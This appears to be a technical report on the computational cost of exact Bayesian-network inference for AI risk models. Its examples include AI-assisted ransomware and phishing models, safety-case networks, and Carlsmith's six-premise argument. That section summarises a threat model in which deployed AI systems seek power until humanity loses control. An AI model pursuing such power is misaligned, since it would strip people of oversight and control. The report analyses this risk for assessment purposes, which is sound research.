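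A counting argument explains where this happens. A narrow graph can always be split into two parts, neither more than about twice the size of the other, by removing a few variables. There are at most 2ⁿ ways to divide n faults into two parts, and a division works only if no alarm has parents on both sides. If each alarm has three parents and one part holds a third of the faults, a random alarm has all its parents on one side with probability (1/3)³ + (2/3)³ = 1/3. A more even division makes this less likely. With m alarms, the expected number of divisions that work is therefore at most 2ⁿ × (1/3)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows if there are more than about 0.63 alarms per fault. Removing a small share of the faults first barely changes this threshold, so above it no small set of variables splits the graph, and the graph cannot be narrow.

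Gao's formulas give these ratios of alarms to faults:

| Parents per alarm | Width stays bounded below | Width grows with the number of faults above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Gao also considered random networks without layers, where an average of just over two parents per variable is enough to make the width grow in proportion to the size of the network. The theorem does not determine the width for values between the two columns of the table. Dias and Lima note that other researchers have since settled the simplest case, a graph with random links between pairs of variables. Its width grows in proportion to its size once the number of links exceeds half the number of variables, which is also the point at which most of the small pieces join into one giant component.

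The effect that these theorems describe in very large networks is already visible in small ones. Dias and Lima measured random logic formulas with three variables per clause and more than four clauses per variable, far above Gao's threshold of 0.63. They took ten formulas of each size and linked any two variables that shared a clause. They used the minimum-fill rule to find an upper limit on the width and a separate method to find a lower limit.

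| Variables | Average lower limit on width | Average upper limit on width |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| 50 | 19.4 | 33.8 |
| 100 | 27.0 | 67.8 |
| 250 | 40.7 | 170.9 |

The upper bounds on the width stay close to two-thirds of the number of variables, which is consistent with the width growing in proportion to size. The lower bounds rise much more slowly, so the results do not confirm proportional growth.

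Dias and Lima then counted solutions. On 100 formulas with 20 variables, variable elimination took 0.004 seconds on average, trying every setting took 0.78 seconds, and the two methods always agreed. At 50 variables, the elimination orders they found had widths of 33 to 36. This ruled out elimination, which would have needed a table of at least 17 billion entries, or about 137 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. But they point out that standard model-counting programs routinely handle formulas of this size, so an exact count was still possible by other methods.

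Gao concluded that purely random networks are poor tests for methods that rely on width, because nearly all such networks are wide. Gao suggested instead generating networks of a chosen width by attaching each new variable to a small group of variables that are already linked to one another. *Exact Greedy Influence Maximization in Linear Time on Bounded-Treewidth Graphs* (2026) tests a method on such graphs. The task is to choose the starting points from which something, such as a message, will spread furthest through a network of uncertain links. The method compiles the graph into a circuit and computes the expected spread exactly. On a workstation with 16 gigabytes of memory and a 30-minute limit for compilation, the experiments covered graphs of width 1 and 2 with up to 100,000 nodes. The benchmark also attempted graphs of up to a million nodes, but some runs are missing from the results.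 Those runs did not hit the time limit, so memory may have been the obstacle.

A model of faults spreading between AI systems could have the same form. The experiment supports the theorem that work grows only in proportion to size when the width is fixed. But the researchers chose the widths themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how wide a real model would be.

### Networks that people built

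Heng, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Decomposition for Bayesian Networks*, estimated the widths of six common test networks. With the minimum-fill rule, the width was 3 for Child, 4 for Alarm and Hailfinder, 6 for Hepar2, 8 for Win95pts and 10 for Pigs. Pigs has more than twenty times as many variables as Child (441 compared with 20) but is only about three times as wide.

Competitions for inference software use much wider networks. *Learning to Guide Local Search for MPE Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2026) lists some chosen for their large widths. These have between 351 and 6,400 variables and widths from 20 to 315. The table below compares some of them with two of the networks that Heng and colleagues used. The last column assumes that every variable has two values.

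| Network | Variables | Width of the order found | Entries in the largest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 20 | 3 | 16 |
| Pigs | 441 | 10 | 2,048 |
| pedigree18 | 1,184 | 20 | about 2.1 million |
| Promedas_60 | 1,076 | 32 | about 8.6 billion |
| BN_61 | 667 | 44 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 40-by-40 grid | 1,600 | 54 | about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| BN_65 | 440 | 65 | about 7.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Pigs and BN_65 have almost the same number of variables, but a phone could run variable elimination on Pigs, while no computer could store the largest table for BN_65. This supports Peyrard and colleagues' conclusion that the number of variables is not the limiting factor.

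Neither group of networks is a fair sample. Researchers picked the competition networks for their width, and a network that nobody could solve was probably less likely to become a standard test. Although benchmarks are good evidence of which structures a computer can handle today, they are weak evidence about the next AI risk model, which may not resemble any of them.

The widths in the table are also upper limits, and some are well above the true width. A 40-by-40 grid has width 40, but the software found an order of width 54. For yes-or-no variables, this makes the largest product about 16,000 (2¹⁴) times larger than necessary. Finding the true width can take a lot of computation. *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings* (2026) compares versions of a program that searches for it and counts how often each one runs out of time. The most successful version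 cuts the graph only where a cut is sure not to affect the answer, and stops early when its upper and lower limits meet. An analyst whose model appears slightly too wide should probably look for a better order before giving up on exact inference.

Running time also depends on how many variables a query covers. Heng and colleagues used Pathfinder, a network with 109 variables and 195 arrows, and gave every variable two values. They computed the joint probabilities of randomly chosen sets of variables and averaged the times over 100 runs on a machine with two server processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. For sets of two variables, a method that first discards irrelevant parts of the network was about 13 times as fast as an ordinary junction tree. For sets of 25, the two methods took almost the same time, and both were slower than for sets of two. A third exact method took about 60 times as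 long for sets of 25 as for sets of two.

This slowdown comes mostly from the size of the output rather than Pathfinder's width. A joint table over 25 yes-or-no variables has about 34 million entries, so just writing it out takes a lot of work. Reviewers of a safety case mostly want the probabilities of single events, which take much less computation.

### A diagnostic network with thousands of findings

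The best-known hard case is QMR-DT, the medical network for which Heckerman designed Quickscore. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (2013) describes a version with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, or about ten parents per finding. This version has 7.6 findings per disease, which is above Gao's upper threshold of 0.17 for a random network with ten parents per finding.

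According to *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (2013), some findings in this network have as many as 150 parents, so the width of the original graph is at least 150. That is too wide for a plain junction tree, and exact inference is possible only because the network uses noisy-OR tables.

The published experiments on QMR-DT are old. Two of the main ones first appeared in 1999, and their absolute timings mean little now. *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* reports that the network was too large for one general exact solver. A program written specially for the task stopped on some cases at a limit of two million multiplications, which a current laptop would complete in a fraction of a second. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013) compares its approximations with exact answers on only the four test cases with fewer than 20 positive findings, because Quickscore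 could solve those.

Faster computers have only modestly raised the number of positive findings Quickscore can handle. Its work doubles with each positive finding, so a machine a thousand times as fast can handle about ten more in the same time. With 600 diseases and 20 positive findings, Quickscore takes about 630 million basic steps, not counting the work for negative findings. A computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes in under a second. Some QMR-DT cases have 50 positive findings, and the same computer would need about 21 years to solve one.

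Compiled circuits did better on networks of this shape. Chavira, Allen and Darwiche compiled random networks that were far too wide for a plain junction tree, and these are the clearest measured case of a circuit succeeding where a junction tree cannot. That success also depends on the noisy-OR tables. The two methods differ less in performance on narrow networks.

### Model counters and fault-tree engines

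Programs that count the solutions of logic formulas have continued to improve, and methods based on width still help. *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (2026) tests d4-dyn, a counter that reuses results across a series of related formulas. A risk modeller who changes one part of a model at a time produces such a series. d4-dyn can also use a tree decomposition to choose which variables to split on. Computing the decomposition takes extra time at the start, but on harder formulas it let the program finish several runs that otherwise timed out.

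In its best configuration, d4-dyn was faster than ganak, another counter, on most families of formulas, but ganak was clearly better on one family. A developer who reports that exact inference failed should therefore have tried more than one program. The results also fit the theorems, which allow a program to do better than the width suggests.

A program can also finish but give a wrong answer. Double precision, the usual way computers store numbers, cannot represent a positive number much smaller than 10⁻³²³. If a calculation multiplies 400 probabilities of 0.1, the computer rounds the result, 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, to zero. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) found that double precision was prone to this kind of failure and to the opposite one with very large numbers. Number formats with a wider range of exponents avoid both. If an "exact" calculation returns a probability of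 zero for a harm that could clearly happen, the reviewer should ask which format the program used.

*BDDs Strike Back* (2022) compared Storm-dft, a fault-tree program that uses binary decision diagrams, with two established tools, SCRAM and XFTA. The test set included railway models with 22 to 54 basic events, industrial models with 36 to 184, random trees with up to 500, and trees from an older collection, Aralia, with up to 1,567. Any ranking of the tools may be out of date, but the sizes show that engineers already work with fault trees larger than a first AI risk model is likely to be.

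Comparable measurements are scarce in the nuclear industry. In *Enhancement Assessment Framework for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools*, Aras and Diaconeasa (2025) found no public benchmark suite for the industry's software and no workable way to move models between tools. They add that many of the programs date from the 1990s and that their calculation engines have not kept up with advances in computing. The programme for *Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026), an American Nuclear Society conference session in November, lists two forthcoming replacements: a system that spreads the calculation over a network of computers, and a new engine called PRAXIS, which is to succeed SCRAM.

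When one of these engines runs fast, it may not be doing exact inference. Many engines list minimal cut sets and then estimate the probability of the top event from the list. One common shortcut, the rare-event approximation, adds up the probabilities of the cut sets. It works well when failures are rare, but if two cut sets each have probability 0.6, it gives a total of 1.2. Aras and Diaconeasa warn that results can be inaccurate when basic events have probabilities above 0.5, which is common in models of floods and earthquakes. Such probabilities could easily be common in models of AI misuse too, where some steps of an attack may be more likely to succeed than to fail.

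### A measured model of a nuclear accident

*Multi-hazard probabilistic safety assessments using Bayesian networks* (Mohan, van Gelder and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest measured counterpart to a large AI risk model. It models a generic modern reactor at the site of a closed plant in Mülheim-Kärlich, Germany. In the modelled accident, the plant loses its outside power supply, all four emergency diesel generators fail, and then a cooling system fails. Floods and earthquakes can breach the dike that protects the site, damage the generators and make an operator more likely to err.

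Mohan and colleagues converted existing fault trees into a Bayesian network and added separate networks for the dike and the operator. They ran everything on a four-core desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Network | Running time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | about 1 second | 272 MB |
| Operator error | 4 seconds | 1,088 MB |
| Dike | 28 seconds | 524 MB |
| Cooling system and generators (742 variables, 1,155 arrows) | 45 seconds | 680 MB |
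| Whole accident as a single network | 840 seconds | 2,536 MB |
| Whole accident as linked parts | 180 seconds | 1,204 MB |

The paper gives no widths, but the memory figures allow a rough estimate. The cooling network used 680 megabytes, enough for about 85 million numbers of 8 bytes each. A table over 27 yes-or-no variables has about 134 million entries, so a junction tree that stored its tables in full could not have had a group of 27 such variables. A random graph with 742 variables and 1,155 links would be well past the density at which width starts to grow with size. Engineers tend to build a plant from systems that interact at only a few points, which probably keeps the network much narrower than a random one.

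The operator network is far smaller than the cooling network but needed more memory. It includes eight factors, such as stress and the time available, which analysts rate on a scale. If each factor has five possible ratings, the eight have 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, compared with 256 for eight yes-or-no factors. Mohan and colleagues observe that variables with many values mainly increase memory use, while continuous variables, such as those in the dike network, mainly increase running time. The software has to divide continuous variables into intervals, which makes that part of the calculation approximate.

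Joining the cooling, dike and operator networks into a single network also increased the running time, from a total of 77 seconds to 840, because floods and earthquakes affect all of them. Mohan and colleagues attribute much of the time in such models to dividing the strength of each hazard into fixed intervals. The version with linked parts is faster because it passes only the probabilities of individual variables from one part to the next. It therefore loses some of the dependence between parts, and an observation in one part cannot update another. Shen's *A Monte Carlo Augmented Bayesian Network Approach* reduced the memory needed for a flood-risk model by using random simulation to remove some of the physical variables and leaving other parts of the model as fault trees and event trees.

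The single network still models only one accident sequence. A complete assessment of a plant covers many, and Mohan and colleagues left out several ways the hazards could damage equipment. Even so, a running time of 14 minutes on an ordinary desktop leaves a lot of room for a larger model.

AI risk models may have more common causes that affect almost everything, but adding one with no parents raises the width by at most one, however many arrows run from it, because the new variable can join every group in the tree decomposition. An analyst could add ten yes-or-no causes of this kind to the 742-variable network and run it once for each of their 1,024 combinations. At 45 seconds a run, this would take about 13 hours on the same desktop and need hardly any extra memory.

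Direct influences between the steps of an attack are a greater threat to tractability, because there can be so many of them. If a modeller drew arrows between steps wherever an influence seemed plausible, without regard to structure, an average of just over two parents per step would put the model in the range where Gao proved that width grows in proportion to size.

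## Published risk models for AI misuse and catastrophe

The AI risk models published so far are small and mostly leave out the direct influences between steps that would make a graph wide. Each is an example of researchers building a model of that form, filling it with numbers and getting an answer. There are hardly any recorded outcomes to check the numbers against, so these examples can't establish that the numbers are right.

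### Cyberattacks with AI assistance

The most detailed published example is a set of nine cyberattack models from the nonprofit SaferAI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents the models, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), describes the method. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use.

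The one model with fully published inputs covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Its baseline, for attackers who get no real help from AI, takes one line:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The model represents AI capability with two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test whether an AI system can solve hacking tasks. Each benchmark is a variable whose value is the hardest task the system can complete. Experts considered five tasks from each benchmark, so each variable has six values, including the baseline. BountyBench influences the number of attackers, the number of attempts and three of the steps, including initial access. Cybench influences three later steps and both kinds of damage, the ransom and the cost of recovery. Four other steps, such as copying the stolen data out of the network, are not linked to a benchmark,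 and the model assumes that two preparatory steps always succeed.

Murray and colleagues ran the ransomware model with 100,000 random draws for each level of AI capability. "Current AI" here means the best systems of October 2025.

| Annual loss | Current AI | AI that solves every task in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $8.8 million | $30 million |
| Most likely value | $103 million | $196 million |
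| 95th percentile | $1.7 billion | $2.9 billion |

For current AI, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. With that much uncertainty in the inputs, even a large computational error would be hard to notice.

### The width of the ransomware model

Murray and colleagues do not report the width, but it can be calculated from their published formulas. Each step is a yes-or-no variable with at most two parents, the previous step and one benchmark. In the moral graph, which links the parents of each variable, the steps form a chain and each benchmark is linked to a run of consecutive steps. Summing out the steps in order involves at most three variables at a time, so by this calculation the width is 2 and the largest product has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 entries. For models with the same pattern, the width is at most 3, whatever the order of the steps and whichever of the two benchmarks is attached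 to each.

Representing the annual loss as a single variable that depends on the attackers, the attempts, the two costs and the last two steps would create a larger group and raise the width to 6. Parent divorcing would lower the width again, because a computer can calculate the products and sum that make up the loss two terms at a time.

Some of the other models split a tactic into techniques joined by AND and OR gates. The method also has a "CHOICE" gate for when the attacker can try only one technique, for instance because a failed attempt would reveal the intrusion. These gates are unlikely to make exact inference computationally demanding, since each joins only the few techniques within one tactic.

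### What the chain of steps assumes

Experts estimated the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous step succeeded. Multiplying these estimates gives the correct probability that every step succeeds if an attacker can only reach a step by completing all the earlier ones, because success at one step then implies success at every step before it. But according to the cyber report, the order of multiplication need not match the order of the attack, and the product can be wrong when the two orders differ.

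In the small attack model with a common cause C, the first step succeeds with probability 0.18, and each later step succeeds with probability 0.5 given only that the previous step did. Multiplying these probabilities for three steps gives 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045. The correct answer is 0.0738, because two successes are stronger evidence for C than one and raise the chance of the third step to 0.82. An expert who understands the question as "given that the attack has got this far" will supply the right number, so the wording of the question matters more here than the method of computation.

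The tables are also missing half their entries. Experts did not estimate the chance that a step succeeds after the previous one failed, since a failed step ends the attack and contributes nothing to the loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the network therefore cannot be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one tactic was to succeed given that another did. An investigator with an incident report would need the missing estimates before any inference method could help, however narrow the graph.

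In every published run, the analysts fixed both benchmark scores. Shared AI capability is a common cause of the steps in the model, but fixing its value stops it from making them dependent. If the network instead took a probability distribution over the scores, the shared cause would make the steps dependent. An analyst could do this by running the model for all 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of scores and averaging the results, which would take negligible computation. Conditioning each factor on both benchmarks would be harder, because experts would have to consider 25 combinations of tasks for each factor instead of five tasks.

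### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Experts gave a range for each number as well as a best guess, so every probability in the model is itself a continuous variable. Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each range. They used the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, for probabilities, and a version with adjustable limits for quantities such as the number of attackers. They then repeatedly drew a value from each distribution and multiplied the values together.

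The average loss can be calculated exactly without random draws. For a given expert and given benchmark scores, the method draws every factor independently, so the mean loss is the product of the factors' means. Calculating it for five experts would take fewer than a hundred multiplications. This is an inference from the published method, which uses simulation for everything.

Percentiles have no such shortcut. Calculating them without simulation would require dividing each factor's range into intervals. With 20 intervals for each of the 14 uncertain factors, a single table would need 20¹⁴ rows, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Multiplying two factors at a time and rounding the result to one of 20 intervals needs tables of only 8,000 entries, but the rounding makes the answer approximate. Simulation is therefore a sensible choice for percentiles, for reasons unrelated to width.

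The simulation does preserve the dependence between a single expert's estimates. Someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the rest, so each draw takes all its factors from one expert, and the choice of expert acts as a common cause. Suppose one expert gives each of ten steps a 0.9 chance of success and another gives each 0.5. Multiplying each expert's estimates separately and then averaging the two results gives the whole attack a 0.175 chance of success, while averaging the estimates at each step and then multiplying gives 0.028.

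Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people, but they left out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They say they did not make every variable depend on every other "for computational reasons". That reason is fair for full dependence among continuous variables, but a model can include this one link without including all the others. Adding a single arrow raises the width by at most one, as adding a common cause does. Even full dependence among ten yes-or-no steps would mean only 1,024 combinations for each level of capability. A computer would handle that instantly, but experts would have to supply up to 1,023 probabilities.

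### Where the cyber estimates come from

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached estimated the effect of AI in the ransomware model. They worked in two rounds with a discussion in between, and each had to supply 50 estimates per round. For the other eight risk models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

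Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The model multiplies these estimates, so the differences compound. In some cases, the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the simulated ones. The graph and the computation were identical, so this gap comes entirely from the inputs.

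In two of the nine models, current AI lowered the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. Exact inference on the same estimates would have produced the same result.

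Some evidence suggests that expert review catches large mistakes, though it comes from only one reviewer. In a test that Murray and colleagues describe, the team gave the reviewer 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. The team also scaled up its baseline ransom payments to the whole industry and got about $600 million a year, against an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the overall scale, but many different sets of step probabilities would produce the same total.

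For a safety case, the most serious omission may be the developer's own safeguards. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability of access, but attackers who are refused help can still attack without it. If a is the probability of access, a better formula is

expected loss = a × (loss with AI) + (1 − a) × (loss without AI)

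This treats access as a common cause of all the steps and takes two runs of the model, one for each value.

### A phishing network for risk thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks often set thresholds in words such as "meaningful uplift", without giving a probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to make such thresholds measurable, and illustrate the idea with phishing. Their network links attackers' advantages, such as an AI system's command of language, to defences such as email filtering. Its final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

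The example is a sketch. Its arrows appear in an illustrative diagram, not a machine-readable list, and the text reports no overall probability of harm. The text does describe some of the variables, such as the increase in phishing volume due to AI. This variable has four possible values and might depend on the availability of AI tools and the effectiveness of current detection. If both of those also have four values, its probability table has 16 rows of four probabilities each. Because these three variables form a family, the width is at least 2.

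Even without a full list of arrows, the size of a network limits how much computation exact inference needs. Ten variables with four values each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, even if every variable is linked to every other. A laptop can sum over those by brute force, so exact inference is feasible for any network of that size. Jackson and colleagues expect early work to produce small and medium-sized networks, but don't settle whether one large network should eventually cover many thresholds. A large network would need a width check, particularly if the same capabilities influenced every type of attack.

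They also suggest that hybrid networks, which mix discrete and continuous variables, may suit thresholds best. These networks have infinitely many combinations of values, so counting combinations no longer gives an upper limit on the computation needed. The software must either handle the continuous distributions by formula, which works only for certain families, or divide them into intervals. With 20 intervals per variable instead of four values, the same ten variables would have about 10¹³ combinations, and the amount of computation would depend heavily on which variables the arrows connect.

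The phishing network improves on the ransomware model by including defences as variables, which matters because AI helps both attackers and defenders. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 54 per cent of recipients clicked on automated, personalised phishing emails, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. In the same study, a language model detected 97.25 per cent of phishing emails without a false alarm. If detection and persuasion were independent, an AI-written email would have a 0.0275 × 0.54, or about 1.5 per cent, chance of getting past the filter and being clicked.

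That figure could be too low, because the emails that get past a filter may well be the most convincing ones. A network can represent this with arrows from the email's quality to both the filter and the employee's response, and another from the filter to the response. These three variables form a triangle of width 2. Modeling the dependence takes little computation, but someone would have to measure how persuasive the undetected emails are.

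So far, Jackson and colleagues have mostly proposed sources for the network's probabilities rather than used them. They list test results, threat reports, user studies and expert judgment, and warn that security companies may overstate threats that help them sell products. They found no standard way to turn an AI system's test score into a probability. Their proposed checks for a finished network include testing whether it would have predicted later incidents from earlier data.

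A Bayesian network is a model, and Monte Carlo simulation is a way of computing answers from it, so an analyst can use both. Their paper instead presents simulation as an alternative to Bayesian networks and describes it as typically needing established historical data. The SaferAI team used the two together, with expert judgment in place of much of the historical data.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

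An older and much simpler model concerns the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* as part of a research project at the funder Open Philanthropy. He broke the argument into six premises and gave his own probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones held. His figures for the period up to 2070 were:

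| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are capable, plan ahead and understand their situation | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways | 0.65 |
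| This grows until humanity has lost power | 0.40 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product is 0.051, which Carlsmith rounded to 5 per cent and called a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

All six premises are yes-or-no variables. Each probability assumes all the earlier premises, so the corresponding graph has an arrow from every premise to every later one. This is the densest graph that six variables can have, and its width is 5. Because the model is small, its largest product still has only 64 entries, and inference takes little computation.

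The graph's density also makes it valid to multiply the probabilities without assuming that the premises are independent. If short timelines make alignment harder, for instance, Carlsmith could account for this when he set the probability of the third premise.

A complete probability table over six yes-or-no variables needs 63 independent numbers, but the argument supplies only six. The other 57 describe what happens when at least one premise fails. They do not affect the probability that all six hold, but many other questions can't be answered without them. Suppose a deployed AI system is caught trying to gain power. To work out how much this should raise the probability that alignment is hard, an analyst must also know how often such incidents would occur if alignment were easy.

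Carlsmith treated 5 per cent as roughly the whole probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, as a reader pointed out in comments on his draft. This is correct only if routes that bypass one of the six premises add almost nothing. Representing those routes with a 1 per cent leak, as in a noisy-OR model, would raise the total from about 5.1 to 6.1 per cent. The SaferAI team also set its leaks to zero, citing simplicity.

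### Converting the argument into a network by machine

Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system meant to use language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Its main complex case is Carlsmith's report. AMTAIR follows an earlier project, MTAIR, whose members built such models by hand.

According to the design chapter, *AMTAIR*, the language model first extracts which claims influence which others. A person can check this structure before the language model extracts the probabilities. Ordinary software then confirms that the graph has no cycles and that the probabilities are consistent, and builds the network.

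This order suits exact inference well because a program could run the minimum-fill rule when a person reviews the structure, and flag a graph that is about to require too much computation.

The thesis includes a standard teaching example with published arrows, in which rain influences both a sprinkler and the wetness of the grass, and the sprinkler also influences the grass. Each variable has two values and the moral graph is a triangle, so the width is 2 and the largest product has eight entries. Carlsmith's argument, once converted to a network, can have a different shape from his six premises, because the arrows depend on how finely the language model divides the text. But whatever its arrows, a network of 25 yes-or-no variables has about 34 million combinations of values, which fit in 270 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Arguments that a person can follow on one diagram will often have fewer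 variables than that.

Transcription errors are a more immediate problem than computation. Meyer's background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists six premises that it attributes to Carlsmith by way of MTAIR, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. Only two of these probabilities match Carlsmith's in the same position. The chapter gives the result as about 0.05, but the listed numbers multiply to 0.064. Comparing the output of an exact inference program with the stated total is an easy way to catch such a mistake, but it would miss six wrong numbers whose product was 0.05.

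Many written arguments also contain few probabilities. *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis, converts a paper on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk into a network. The people who did the conversion had to infer probability ranges from phrases such as "probably enhances" and "may intensify", so the numbers are close to guesswork. The conversion still improved the argument's structure, because the network shows several common causes that a plain list of premises would have hidden. For example, compromised political decision-making affects more than one route to harm.

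### Defenders who adapt and other feedback

The ransomware model and the phishing network both describe a single period. Over several years, successful attacks would lead companies to improve their defences, better defences would change which attacks people attempt, and the resulting changes in profit would attract or drive away attackers. A Bayesian network cannot represent this loop directly, because its graph cannot contain cycles.

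| Model | Shared AI capability | Adaptation by defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Two benchmark scores, fixed in each run | Left out |
| Phishing | Variables such as command of language | Defences included, but without change over time |
| Carlsmith's six premises | Allowed for in each probability | Any response has to fit inside the six probabilities |
| Converted arguments | Shared variables, if the text implies them | Only as far as a graph without cycles allows |

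Meyer writes in the background chapter that new tools for AI policy must capture feedback loops, and that Bayesian networks address each of the chapter's requirements for such tools. This overstates what a single network can do. AMTAIR's own software requires a graph without cycles, so modeling an argument that contains a loop means removing an arrow or rewriting the argument.

Murray and colleagues left out defenders' reactions because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would. They accept that cybercrime changes quickly and that analysts will have to keep updating and replacing such models. In one survey they cite, the average ransom payment fell by half within a year. Updating the inputs keeps a model current but cannot show how today's safeguards would change attackers' behaviour next year.

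A dynamic Bayesian network can represent the feedback loop between attacks and defences without a cycle, because this year's attacks influence next year's defences. Suppose a modeller tracks AI capability, the strength of defences and the number of attackers, with five levels for each, and lets all three influence one another from year to year. Each yearly step then involves three variables from one year and three from the next, which have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Ten years require about 156,000 combinations, which a computer can process in well under a second.

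The probabilities would take far longer to obtain. Each of the three variables needs a table with 5³ = 125 rows, one for each combination of last year's levels, and four independent numbers per row. That makes 1,500 numbers, even if the same tables apply every year. A modeller could reduce this number with a simple rule, such as defences rising by one level after a year of heavy losses, and then use exact inference to calculate the risk the rule implies for later years.

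## Safety arguments converted into Bayesian networks

Besides modelling the attack paths that might lead to harm, a Bayesian network can represent the safety case itself. Its variables are then the claims in the argument, and its probabilities measure how strongly an assessor should believe them. The main output is the probability of the top claim, for example that deploying a system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

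This belief is not simply 1 minus the probability of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects the two:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

where P is the belief that the argument is right. Suppose P is 0.95, and the yearly chance of serious harm is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the 5 per cent doubt about the argument.

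### From claims to probability tables

*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) sets out a procedure for converting an argument into a network. In its main example, a system is acceptably safe because its developers have identified all the significant hazards and dealt with each one. They have eliminated one of the two hazards, and the other has a probability of less than one in a million per hour. The evidence comes from a review, testing and formal verification, which is mathematical proof about the software.

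The conversion works as follows:

1. Each claim becomes a variable with two values, satisfied and not satisfied.
2. Each piece of evidence becomes a variable without parents, which the analyst fixes as satisfied. Definitions, assumptions and other context get the same treatment.
3. Each inference rule becomes a variable that is either sound or not. A rule states why the sub-claims or evidence justify a claim, for example "a hazard that passes these tests is under control".
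4. Arrows run to each claim from its sub-claims or evidence, its inference rule and any context it needs.
5. Doubts about the quality of the evidence become claims of their own, such as "the testing tool works correctly", with arrows to the claims that rely on that evidence.

The table for a claim is an AND gate. If the argument supplies everything the rule requires, the claim has probability 1 when all its parents hold and 0 otherwise. The zeros are deliberately pessimistic, because a claim may be true even though one of the reasons given for it is false. Experts find it hard to say how likely that is, so Nešić and colleagues leave those cases out and treat the result as a lower limit. If the sub-claims are independent given the evidence, the limit is a product:

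belief in a claim ≥ belief in its rule × belief in each of its sub-claims

In the example, the rules that link evidence to claims have probabilities of 0.9 for the review, 0.95 for testing and 0.99 for formal verification. Four claims about the tools and the competence of the staff have 0.99 each. The remaining rules follow from logic and accepted definitions, so they have probability 1. The belief that the system is acceptably safe is at least

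0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99⁴ = 0.81

Nešić and colleagues then added 18 hazards, as in one of the counterexamples that NASA researchers had used against earlier methods, and the belief fell to 0.56. When the evidence for one of the 20 hazards was missing, the belief fell to 0.057.

The lower limit holds when calculating upward through the argument to the top claim, but not for every question about the network. Suppose a claim rests on two independent sub-claims, each with probability 0.9, and the claim turns out to be false. The AND table gives a probability of 0.47 that the first sub-claim is still true. If the claim had an even chance of being true when only the second sub-claim failed, the correct figure would be 0.31. An investigator who wants to know which part of an argument failed therefore needs more realistic tables.

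### The width of an argument

If every element of the argument supports only one claim, the width of the network equals the largest number of parents of any variable. Evidence and context don't count towards this number, because the analyst has fixed their values. A claim with three sub-claims and one uncertain rule has four parents, so an argument made up of such claims has width 4, and inference needs products of at most 32 entries.

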